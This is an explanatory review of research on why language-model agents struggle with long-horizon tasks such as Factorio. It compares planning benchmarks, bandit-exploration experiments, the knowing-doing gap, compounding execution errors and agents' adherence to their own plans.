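Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the familiar problems than the best planning program, and only 14 fewer when the names were replaced with random strings. It may have recognised some of the disguised problems, because its written reasoning often identified four of the eight domains from their structure, for example by noticing that a grid with pushable objects was Sokoban. But recognition doesn't explain the result, since the drop was seven problems both in those four domains and in the four it never identified.

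PlanBench's near-zero scores on problems with disguised names describe models from 2023 and 2024, as does o1-preview's failure on Blocksworld problems of more than 20 steps. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 new Blocksworld problems, and 31 when the names were replaced with random ones.

Corrêa and colleagues also report several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps that GPT-5 wrote for the lift. These plans show that a model can keep track of a very long sequence, but not necessarily that it compared many possible futures. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the simple method of putting everything on the table first. Models did especially well in domains with repetitive actions. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) similarly argues that counting solved problems proves that models can plan, but that it can hide how they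 do it and how good the plans are.

Sokoban is a better test of foresight because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, against 22 for the best planning program. It solved 16 of the rover problems, against 34 for LAMA. These results are the strongest signs in the comparison that a 2026 model still has the weakness, although the planning programs also failed more than half of the Sokoban problems. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say that planning programs still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

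### Writing the whole plan in advance

A model with little foresight should do much better at choosing the next action than at writing a complete plan. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 models on everyday work with software tools. In some tasks the model wrote the whole plan in advance, while in others it saw what had happened so far and chose the next one to three actions.

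As expected, GPT-4o did worse on whole plans (19.5 per cent correct) than on next actions (57.6 per cent). The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Pro (71.3 and 80.1 per cent) and nearly gone for GPT-5 (74.5 and 77.4 per cent). The two kinds of task mostly differed in content, but Sun and colleagues also found a gap when they compared both on the same 300 samples. A language model graded the answers against reference solutions, which is weaker evidence than running a plan to see whether it works.

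When the researchers added irrelevant tools to the list, GPT-5's score also fell more on whole plans (22 points) than on next actions (about 7 points).

*HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) requires longer plans and harder early choices. It uses a role-playing game with 70 locations, 25 kinds of monster and 208 items. A typical task is to defeat a particular monster. The model has to calculate which equipment is just sufficient to win, trace each item back to its raw materials, and write a program that gathers, crafts and fights in the right order. It can't revise the program along the way, so a mistake in choosing equipment spoils every later step.

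The tests included 180 tasks at nine levels of difficulty. In an additional version of the hardest level, the character starts unskilled and has to practise on simple goods before it can make better ones. This resembles research in Factorio because in both, early effort brings benefits only later.

| Model | All levels | Hardest level | Hardest level, starting unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 91.7% | 80% | 65% |
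| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 55% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 25% | 10% |
| o3 | 60.6% | 5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 44.4% | 10% | 0% |

Four of these five models either lost most of their success at the hardest level when they also had to plan the practice, or had rarely succeeded there to begin with. Grok-4 lost much less, so not all language models share this difficulty. The last two columns are based on about 20 tasks each, so small differences are unreliable. Reasoning helped a great deal. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.2 per cent of tasks across all levels.

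The stronger models failed mainly by choosing the wrong equipment. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that was the only error in 22.2 per cent of all tasks, while errors in carrying out an otherwise sound plan accounted for 1.1 per cent. This supports the view that the weak point is planning rather than execution. However, choosing equipment involves a lot of arithmetic about damage and resistance, and a miscalculation would look the same in the results as poor foresight.

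The models did not run out of tokens either. Anokhin and colleagues capped most models at 40,000 reasoning tokens, and none exceeded the cap. Only GPT-5 and Grok-4 reasoned for much longer as the tasks became harder, so the others may have stopped reasoning too soon. Output limits may matter more in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison, where Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its reasoning tokens on problems with random names.

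Anokhin and colleagues also tried a harness in which one agent divided the task into parts and another criticised the result. At the third level of difficulty, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 15 to 60 per cent. This may count against the claim that models gain nothing from criticising their own plans, although dividing up the task could explain the improvement. The success rate was only 10 per cent with a more elaborate harness that had extra specialist agents.

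The HeroBench results include no 2026 models. Grok-4 solved most of the ordinary tasks, so only the harder versions could usefully test newer models.

### UltraHorizon: long runs in an unknown world

Unlike the planner in Blocksworld, which knows all the rules, an agent often has to discover them. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces three environments with hidden rules. In one, the agent moves around a grid and works out how each of five letters affects its score and energy. In another, it enters pairs of letter sequences and infers the five rules that transform them. In the third, it breeds alien organisms in a laboratory to learn how they inherit their traits. The agent has a set target in all three, which is to submit a description of the rules for a language model to mark.

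Ordinary runs averaged more than 60 tool calls, and the longest settings more than 400. The five models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, all scored below people. Luo and colleagues again reported much higher scores for people when they presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They have published no results for 2026 models, so it is unknown whether newer models have closed the gap.

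They varied the number of hidden rules on the grid to separate the length of a task from its difficulty, and set no limit on how long GLM-4.5 could explore. The third row below gives their percentage scores as the number of rules found.

| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (% of available points) | 34.4 | 14.1 | 9.37 | 7.03 | 5.62 |
| Rules found per run | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
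| Tool calls per run | 46 | 70 | 84 | 87 | 88 |

The agent's falling score looks at least as much like weak exploration as like an inability to plan far ahead, although Luo and colleagues take it as a sign that length is the main obstacle. The points available increase with the number of rules, but the agent found about the same number of rules in every setting. It made only twice as many tool calls with five rules as with one. The inference was also hard even in the shortest version, where the agent failed to identify the only rule about two times in three.

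The models also tended to stop early. In the letter-sequence task, each of the five models averaged between 54 and 99 tool calls when the number of experiments was fixed, and fewer than 25 when it could decide when to finish. Forcing GLM-4.5 to continue didn't reliably help. On the grid, its score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150, and in the breeding laboratory it did best with the smallest allowance.

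Memory was part of the problem, as it may have been in Factorio. Agents did better on longer runs with a harness that cleared the history whenever it was nearly full and prompted them to reread their notes.

### Giving the agent a planning program

An agent can do some of its planning outside the model. Valmeekam and colleagues found that Fast Downward, a standard planning program, solved all 600 PlanBench problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each, on an ordinary computer and at almost no cost. Running o1-preview on similar problems cost about $42 per 100. The researchers point out that even ordinary language models are good at translating a problem into a formal language, which a planner can then solve.

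Kambhampati and colleagues recommend a related arrangement, which they call LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, outside programs check it, and the model tries again until the plan passes. If the checks are sound, any plan that passes is sound too. Their claim that language models can't plan therefore applies only to models working alone, and an agent with the right harness could plan well even if that claim were correct.

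This works only if the planner or checker has an accurate description of the world. A Factorio agent could in principle write a small simulation of its factory and use it to compare designs, but it would first have to learn how the machines behave. A planner like Fast Downward also needs a specific goal. An agent told to "build the largest factory possible" would still have to decide what goal to give the planner.

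## The view that models can plan but choose poor objectives

Like a planning program, a language model may need someone else to give it a goal. On this view, a model works competently towards a goal it is given but chooses poor goals for itself. Hopkins and colleagues explained the small factories of DeepSeek and Gemini this way. If they are right, better planning alone won't produce large factories, because the agent will plan carefully for a poor goal.

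Researchers have looked into two possible reasons why a model that can solve a problem would be bad at choosing one. The model may be greedy, settling on whatever has worked best so far without trying or building anything else. Or it may lack practice at choosing problems, because developers train models on tasks that somebody else has specified. The evidence on greed is better, but most of it comes from a problem much simpler than running a factory.

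### Greedy choice and the multi-armed bandit

Researchers usually study greedy choice with the multi-armed bandit problem. An agent chooses among several buttons, called arms, and tries to collect as much reward as it can in a fixed number of presses. Each press gives a random reward around that button's average, which the agent doesn't know. If the agent sticks with the first good button, it may miss a better one, but if it keeps testing all of them, it wastes presses on the bad ones.

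The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is a standard way to balance the two. It gives each arm a a score U(a), and the agent presses the arm with the highest score:

U(a) = m(a) + √(c / n(a))

Here m(a) is the average reward from the arm so far, n(a) is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and c sets the size of a bonus for uncertainty. In the textbook version, for rewards between 0 and 1, c is 2 ln t, where t is the number of presses so far. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, set c to 1 in their worked examples. An arm the agent has never pressed has an infinite bonus, so an agent following the rule tries every arm once before repeating any.

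Suppose an agent has pressed three buttons eleven times in total, and c is 1:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Green | 2 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| Blue | 1 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A greedy agent presses red, which has the best average. An agent following UCB presses green, because two presses are too few to tell whether green is really worse. If green then gives a reward of 0.1, its score falls to 0.88 and the agent goes back to red. If the reward is 1.0, green's score rises to 1.18 and the agent presses green again.

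### What the Gemma 2 models did

Schmied and colleagues gave this problem to the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of small open models that Google released in 2024. Each model played 64 bandits for 50 presses each. The prompt described a room of coloured buttons, told the model to maximise its total reward, and listed the earlier presses with their rewards. This is a score-only setting, since nobody told the model which button to look for.

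With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40 per cent of them on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65 per cent. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried only 45 per cent. The models did most of their exploring within ten presses, then kept returning to the best button they had found. When told to answer without reasoning first, they tried only about a quarter of the buttons in the ten-button version.

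Leaving buttons untried isn't always a mistake. With twenty buttons, the 9B and 27B models lost less reward over the 50 presses than UCB. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short run, but the prompt stated how many presses the agent had, and in a run that short, settling early was the better policy. The ten-button result is stronger evidence of a fault, because the models collected less reward than UCB.

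The wording of the problem also had a large effect on how much the model explored, even though it didn't change the rewards. When the researchers labelled the buttons with numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost 90 per cent of the buttons when there were ten and 60 per cent when there were twenty. Perhaps models tend to work through numbered options in order.

The problem nearly disappeared when the harness was changed to make the agent press every button once at the start. With this change, the 27B model came close to UCB. So the model could choose well among buttons it had tried, and its main weakness was not trying the others. This fits the view that models are competent once someone has made the opening choices for them.

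The smallest model had a cruder tendency to repeat the most frequent button press, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. They took short histories of random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and recorded the model's next choice. The 2B model chose the most repeated button 96 per cent of the time, even though its history showed a better one. The 27B model did this only 14 per cent of the time, and was greedy instead. The researchers suspect that frequency bias comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue existing text, but they did not test this.

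### Working out the right button and pressing another

Models sometimes state the right action and then do something else, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Schmied and colleagues measured it in the 27B model. At each step they told the model to write out the UCB rule, calculate every button's score, and act on the result. They gave it up to 2,048 tokens instead of the usual 256. A calculation counted as correct if it gave the right button the highest score, even if the exact numbers were wrong.

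The model's calculations were correct 87 per cent of the time. But in 58 per cent of those cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, and in only 21 per cent did it press the button that the rule selected. (The paper is inconsistent about these figures. Its introduction puts the greedy share at 64 per cent, and its appendix puts the correct calculations at 89 per cent.)

All of these greedy errors must have happened while at least one button was untried, because the researchers counted a choice as greedy if it had the highest score among the buttons already tried but not among all the buttons. Once the agent has tried every button, those two groups are the same. The knowing-doing gap in this experiment is therefore largely the same failure to try new buttons, except that the model had just worked out that it should try them.

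This is arguably a problem with execution rather than a poor choice of objective, because the researchers had told the model exactly which rule to follow. An agent with this fault in Factorio might write that it needs a laboratory and then make another batch of chests. Someone who saw only its actions would conclude that it had poor objectives, even though the ones in its notes were good.

Not all small models identify the right arm as often as Gemma 2 27B. *PaperGuide* (2026) describes a similar test of Qwen2.5-7B with three arms, in which the model's reasoning identified the right arm in only 13.7 per cent of steps. Random guessing would identify it a third of the time, so the model must often have failed to produce a usable calculation. When its reasoning did identify the right arm, the model acted on it 41.6 per cent of the time, so failing to identify the right arm was a bigger problem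 for this model than failing to choose it.

Two papers from October 2026 report related gaps outside bandit tasks. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents in text-based grid worlds. They estimated what each model believed from its answers to questions and its internal activity, and found that the model often had the information it needed but didn't act on it. They caution that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

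*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) finds the knowing-doing gap to be the main source of error for every strong system tested, including a reasoning model. It treats the gap as several faults. Some models fail to combine the facts they have, some get distracted by irrelevant details, and some choose the wrong next sub-goal. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands, a fast model that answers without deliberating read the situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal still raised its score by 16 points, while giving it more facts had no such effect. This is fairly direct evidence that the model lacked sub-goals more than information, although it did not choose the chore itself.

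### What training changed

Training can reduce greedy choice. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the two smaller models, which wrote out their reasoning, pressed a button, and received the bandit's reward. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the 2B model tried had risen by about 12 percentage points when there were ten buttons and 13 points when there were twenty. Its exploration fell at first and rose only later in training. It also became less likely to copy buttons repeated in its history, but still did so when the history was very repetitive. Both models lost less reward after training.

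The models explored more when they were rewarded for it. The researchers added one point whenever an agent pressed a button it hadn't yet tried, a very simple kind of milestone reward, and the share of buttons tried rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Imitation worked even better, and a 2B model trained on 32,000 example runs of UCB performed about as well as UCB itself.

Most of this training and testing used bandits. The exception is tic-tac-toe, where each move changes what the agent can do next. The 2B model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale where −1 means losing every game and 1 means winning every game. The researchers trained the model on tic-tac-toe to get this improvement, so the result doesn't show whether an agent that learns to explore in bandits would explore better elsewhere.

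### Greed in other models

GPT-4 showed the same weakness in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems where one arm gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the other four did so 40 per cent of the time. In more than 60 per cent of its 500-press runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm early on and never returned to it, much as a greedy algorithm does. Other combinations of model and prompt failed by pressing all the arms about equally often.

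Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when its prompt hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and supplied each arm's average reward so far. With the rest of the prompt unchanged, it failed when it had to keep track of the rewards itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that such summaries may not be available in harder problems, where an agent may try each option only a few times and averages don't condense the history much.

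Model size does not reliably predict greed in small models. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that two 8B models explored too little, while Qwen3-14B behaved much like Qwen3-32B. But in *TextBandit* (2025), where the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2 per cent of the time and Qwen3-8B only 37.5 per cent. Qwen3-8B kept trying to reason when the task required a short answer, so its low score may have a cause other than greed.

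Similar failures occur when the options are related. In one task from *Failing to Explore* (2026), models must find the highest point of a hidden landscape with a limited number of queries. Qwen2.5-7B often committed early to a local peak and spent most of its remaining queries nearby. Across all the paper's tasks, simple programs that first explored and then exploited what they found consistently beat the language models.

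### Models that mean to explore

The most detailed evidence on newer models comes from experiment design in chemistry and biology. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven sets of published results. In one, the agent looks for the best of 1,728 combinations of ingredients, temperature and concentration for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it chooses five combinations and sees how well each worked. The other six follow the same pattern, and all are score-only settings. No arrangement of the models clearly beat the average of the statistical methods used for the same task.

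The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of passages, according to a second language model that read them. The models usually tested at least some of the ingredients or settings they had described as worth exploring. But their choices stayed close to combinations they had already tested, closer than those of any statistical method except one that changes a single ingredient of the best result so far. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how new or unusual its choices were, but it correlated weakly with how many new ingredients and settings it tried.

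Akke and colleagues trace this to an overreaction to the data in the prompt. They estimated each model's beliefs about the best ingredients after every round. A rational agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move next, because it would already have changed them. But the models' beliefs moved too far after new results and then tended to move partway back. These swings were about three times as large after the first results as later on. The researchers call the underlying problem "context-stickiness", meaning that the models reason from the examples in the prompt and propose more of the same.

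To encourage exploration, Akke and colleagues added an instruction to consider every candidate and to think about reducing uncertainty for later rounds. None of their three measures of exploration changed significantly, though the models avoided uncertain options slightly less. The researchers tested only one wording and warn against drawing a strong conclusion from it.

Removing the earlier results from the prompt worked much better. The agent had a statistical tool that could still use those results to suggest what to try. With both the tool and the results, the agent's exploration moved about halfway towards that of statistical methods that actively seek uncertain options. With the tool alone, it explored about as much as a standard statistical method. But some of that exploration must come from the tool, because the agent could no longer see the data and had to rely on the tool's suggestions.

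The extra exploration had no measurable effect on the scores. Staying close to known results may have helped on some problems and hurt on others, and seven datasets are too few to tell. The study therefore shows that 2026 models choose narrowly, but not that this hurts their performance.

Akke and colleagues conclude that the models intend to explore but lack the ability to do it well. This counts against the view that models choose poor objectives, because the models' overall aim was sensible and they went wrong in deciding which experiments would serve it. But each of those decisions is a small choice of sub-goal, so the study supports a narrower claim, that models can have a good general strategy and still pick poor next steps.

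### From buttons to factories

A bandit problem doesn't involve investment, which is what makes factory-building hard. *DORA Explorer* (2026) describes the bandit as a problem with a single state and as a minimal "unit test" for exploration. Pressing a button doesn't change the buttons, so no press can make a later one more valuable. By contrast, a drill in Factorio is worth building only because it changes what the factory can produce afterwards.

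Even an agent that followed UCB perfectly could fail to build a machine. If the agent in the earlier example treats "craft" and "build" as two independent options, it sees no reward each time it tries building, because the machine gives none until it is finished. With the textbook bonus, scaled to the rewards in that example, the agent would spend only about 15 of its 5,000 steps on building, so it would never finish the machine or discover its reward. An agent also needs some idea of what a sequence of actions leads to, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues accordingly list exploration and planning as separate abilities.

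An agent can also invest well without exploring. A button's colour doesn't indicate its reward, so an agent has to press the button to find out. But a model may already know from players' guides that electric drills are worth building. If it keeps making chests anyway, a lack of curiosity about unknown options doesn't explain the choice.

Context-stickiness might still connect the two cases. After ten programs that make wooden chests, an agent that reasons mainly from its history will probably suggest more of them. Frequency bias would have the same result in a weaker model. But nobody has tested either explanation on the Factorio runs, and Gemini 2 is a much larger model than the one that showed strong frequency bias.

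*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes a closer test. The agent moves step by step through a network of linked facts to reach an answer. Some first steps are "myopic traps", which rank near the top on their immediate score but lead somewhere much worse than another available step, for example to a place from which the agent can't reach the answer. Choosing a trap resembles setting a short-sighted sub-goal, and the researchers know which choice was better because they can see the whole network. But the goal of reaching the answer is fixed, so a trapped agent may have failed to look ahead rather than chosen a poor objective.

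Schmied and colleagues acknowledge that bandits differ from agents' usual work. They chose bandits because other environments mix exploration with complications such as delayed rewards. They expect their findings to carry over to larger models, and suggest next testing agents in environments such as the survival game Crafter, where agents must explore on the way to a distant goal.

### Practice at solving, but not at choosing

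Another argument concerns how developers train models. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score each attempt, which is easiest when the task has an outcome that can be checked. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the agent receives a goal in words and gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Every action then serves the given task, a pattern the paper calls "exploitative". Since the agent never chooses a goal, it is never rewarded for choosing a better one. A model could therefore become very good at solving tasks without any practice at choosing them.

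The argument is plausible but has gaps. A model's pretraining text contains many examples of people choosing goals, in business plans, diaries and strategy guides. Long tasks also give models some practice at choosing sub-goals, even when somebody else sets the final goal. An agent building a working program must decide which part to write first, and poor choices make success less likely. The argument is therefore strongest when the agent is given no goal, and weaker for Factorio, where the agent has a general aim and must choose the steps towards it.

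Training on open-ended scores also may not solve the problem. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for agents mostly refines what the original model already does. If a model almost never proposes building a laboratory, it will have few chances to learn that laboratories raise its score. The paper's method has the model write many strategies before it acts, with extra steps to keep them varied. This improved training on tasks that the original model failed even after many attempts.

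### An agent that writes its own tasks

Nachkov and colleagues found that a small agent solved its own tasks well but chose them badly. They gave Qwen3-4B a folder of files, including the agent's own source code, and tools to list, read and write them. In each run, the agent proposed a task and solved it by writing and running code. It could save notes to a file, and these were its only memory between runs. The system prompt encouraged it to be curious and explore its surroundings, but no user gave it a goal.

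Left alone, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs that tested for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in training data. The agent looked at its files only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones.

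The repetition was partly a failure of memory, because much of it came from poor note-taking. Sometimes the agent didn't record that it had finished a task, and sometimes it saved the result but not the task itself. In either case, it could propose the same task, such as writing a palindrome checker, again in the next run. The tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged the agent to save the task, its actions and the outcome together.

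The agent also chose better tasks in its next run when a user asked for more novel ones, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it. It handled detailed instructions well, even across several files, but failed when instructions were deliberately vague. Sometimes it gave up early, and sometimes it didn't explore enough to work out what the user meant.

These observations describe a gap between guided and unguided performance but don't measure it. It is also hard to say how bad the agent's choices were, because it had no score to maximise and nothing in its instructions made a dull project like a calculator the wrong choice.

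### Is training the cause?

Nachkov and colleagues explain their results by saying that the model had "likely" never learned to generate tasks. They didn't test this explanation, for example by training the model to choose tasks and checking whether its choices improved. They propose to do so in future work.

The bandit experiments come closer to a test, because training made the Gemma models less greedy. This shows that more practice helps, but not that too little practice made the models greedy in the first place. The models were also greedy in a setting where the goal was perfectly clear. A convincing test would compare the same model before and after training on specified tasks to see whether it had become worse at choosing its own.

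There is better evidence that models favour options they have often read about. In the chemical reaction with 1,728 combinations, the best choice for one ingredient was the compound CgMe-PPh. An alternative, X-Phos, appears 435 times in two large collections of training text, while CgMe-PPh doesn't appear at all. When GPT-5.4 saw the real names, it included CgMe-PPh in 5.6 per cent of its choices and X-Phos in 63.3 per cent. When Akke and colleagues disguised the whole problem so that the model couldn't tell it was about chemistry, it included CgMe-PPh in 48.5 per cent and X-Phos in 12.3 per cent.

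GPT-5.4 sometimes described CgMe-PPh as possibly worth exploring and then left it out. Qwen3.5 also avoided the compound when it saw the name, while the other three models showed no clear effect. So familiarity can steer a capable model away from the best option, much as it may have steered the smaller one towards calculators. Familiarity can also help, because a model can use what it has read to rule out many bad options at once. Across all seven datasets, the models did slightly better on average with the real names than with the disguised ones, but the difference varied so much that it could have been due to chance.

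## The view that plans fail in the carrying out

On this view, a model can choose a good objective and work out sensible steps, but still build only a small factory because it carries out the plan badly. It may put a machine one tile out of line, forget why it was collecting copper, or keep doing a preparatory job long after it has done enough. Someone who saw only its actions would find a string of small, disconnected projects and wrongly conclude that it never looked ahead.

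*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) distinguishes sub-plan errors from action-level errors in its classification of agents' failures. An agent makes a sub-plan error when it understands the goal but divides it badly, and an action-level error when it has a suitable plan but does the wrong thing. Action-level errors can look minor individually, but over a long run they can use up the agent's budget of steps or damage its earlier work before it notices.

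### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps don't affect each other, and one mistake ruins the run. The chance of two right steps in a row is p × p, and the chance of H right steps is pᴴ. To find the length at which half of all runs succeed, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

pᴴ = 0.5, so H × ln p = ln 0.5, and H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Length at which half of runs succeed | Share of 5,000-step runs that succeed |
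|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | practically none |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 61% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation and calls the result the horizon length, which is a property of the agent, unlike the horizon of a task. When errors are rare, the horizon length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete runs ten times as long. An improvement in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent has this effect, but it would look trivial on a test of single steps.

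The formula is the same whether the agent chooses a step badly or executes it badly, so a success rate that falls as runs get longer doesn't by itself favour this view over the view that models can't plan far ahead.

Real agents can also repair some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of them before they do lasting harm, the chance that any one step ruins the run falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). At 99 per cent accuracy, repairing 30 per cent of mistakes extends the horizon length from 69 steps to about 99. Repairing 90 per cent extends it to 693, as would making a tenth as many mistakes and repairing none.

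A harness can reduce mistakes and still make the agent worse at recovering from them. *LEAD* (2026) reports that dividing a long puzzle into isolated steps makes execution steadier, but strict division prevents the agent from recovering from an error. On Checkers Jumping, in which two sets of pieces change places, OpenAI's o4-mini failed beyond size 11 with strict division but reached size 13 with a method designed to allow recovery.

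The assumption of constant accuracy also fails if one mistake makes the next more likely. This does not change pᴴ when a single mistake is fatal, because the run has already failed. It matters for an agent that can recover, because the agent has to repair its mistakes while making new ones more often.

### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they have nothing to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that matched 100 common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary held all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

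They ran the task 100 times on each of seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told the models to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, its average accuracy over those turns was below about 95.5 per cent.

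Models stayed nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers they received directly, and it was lower when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to keep track of a changing state while doing something else. A Factorio agent constantly has to do this, because it has to know where its belts run while it writes the code for the next machine.

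Writing the state down may help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter stayed accurate. It contrasts this with another 2026 experiment, in which the agent made 196 dependent tool calls and lost its unwritten count of the rounds.

### Errors that breed errors

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history was entirely correct, models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations of text will follow errors with more errors.

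Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained wrong answers. But self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so soon, because that measurement stops at the first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes to imitate.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. At turn 100, they were as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text, or because the harness deleted their earlier reasoning, so they approached each turn afresh.

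Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers looked for the largest number of words a model could add up in one turn while being right at least 80 per cent of the time. The last column below shows the formula applied to their results, with 0.8 in place of 0.5.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
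| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six steps. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 was already accurate enough that slips of this kind would rarely spoil a run of a few hundred steps. But adding numbers is much simpler than running a factory, and Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

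Telling a model to check its own totals did not reliably help. The Gemma 3 models improved at first but filled their context window sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while checking. Hiding all but the latest turns worked much better, because the model can continue from the last total alone. In Factorio, hiding earlier turns would also hide where the machines are. A harness designer therefore has to choose between keeping old mistakes in the history and risking the loss of the plan.

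Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, and estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on general assistant questions, 33 per cent in online shopping and 48 per cent in the simulated household ALFWorld. The estimate is loose because the categories they searched include inefficient plans and misjudged progress, which someone else might count as poor planning. GPT-4o's 78 identical errors in Factorio look like self-conditioning too, but nobody has tested that by giving the model a clean history.

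### Plans that agents write and then abandon

In most agent tasks, the model writes its own plan but may not follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three recent open models write a plan and then work through the task one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Agents followed their plans in only 12 to 45 per cent of runs on three of the four sets of tasks, depending on the model and the tasks. On the fourth, a set of web tasks called WebArena, they followed them in 42 to 68 per cent.

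In ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B followed its longer plans less often. It followed 36.5 per cent of its plans with four or five steps, 9.5 per cent of those with six or seven, and 1.2 per cent of those with eight to ten.

Good agents sometimes revise their plans, so leaving one isn't always a mistake. Oota and colleagues therefore also built harnesses that enforced the type of plan, for example by having one instance of the model assign sub-goals to others. Success rose from 48 to 92 per cent in ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. This suggests that some of the abandoned plans would have worked. But the best type of harness in ALFWorld tried several plans and kept the most promising run, so extra attempts probably account for part of the gain.

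The models were also poor at deciding what type of plan a task needed. For every combination of model and task set, using the single best type of plan on every task worked better than letting the model choose.

### A year in business with a short memory

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could stick to a strategy while running a simulated start-up for a year. The agent begins with $200,000 and eight employees, and tries to finish with as much money as possible. It accepts contracts from six clients, assigns staff and decides when to advance the clock. Completing a client's contracts builds trust, which can halve the work on later ones, while a strong record in a field brings better-paid offers. Early choices therefore bring benefits months later, although each completed contract also raises wages.

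About a third of the clients are traps. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. Missing it costs 35 per cent of the advertised fee. Nothing identifies these clients in advance, so the agent has to infer who they are from its failures.

The harness kept only the last 20 turns of a run that lasted hundreds. The agent could save notes on a scratchpad, which the harness included in every prompt. The setting was score-only but fairly guided, because the prompt also laid out a routine for each turn.

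He et al. ran each of 12 models three times. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 with over $1 million. The paper's conclusion states that only these three grew their capital, but its results section reports that five models made a profit on average. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged $394,000 and never went bankrupt. The other seven lost money.

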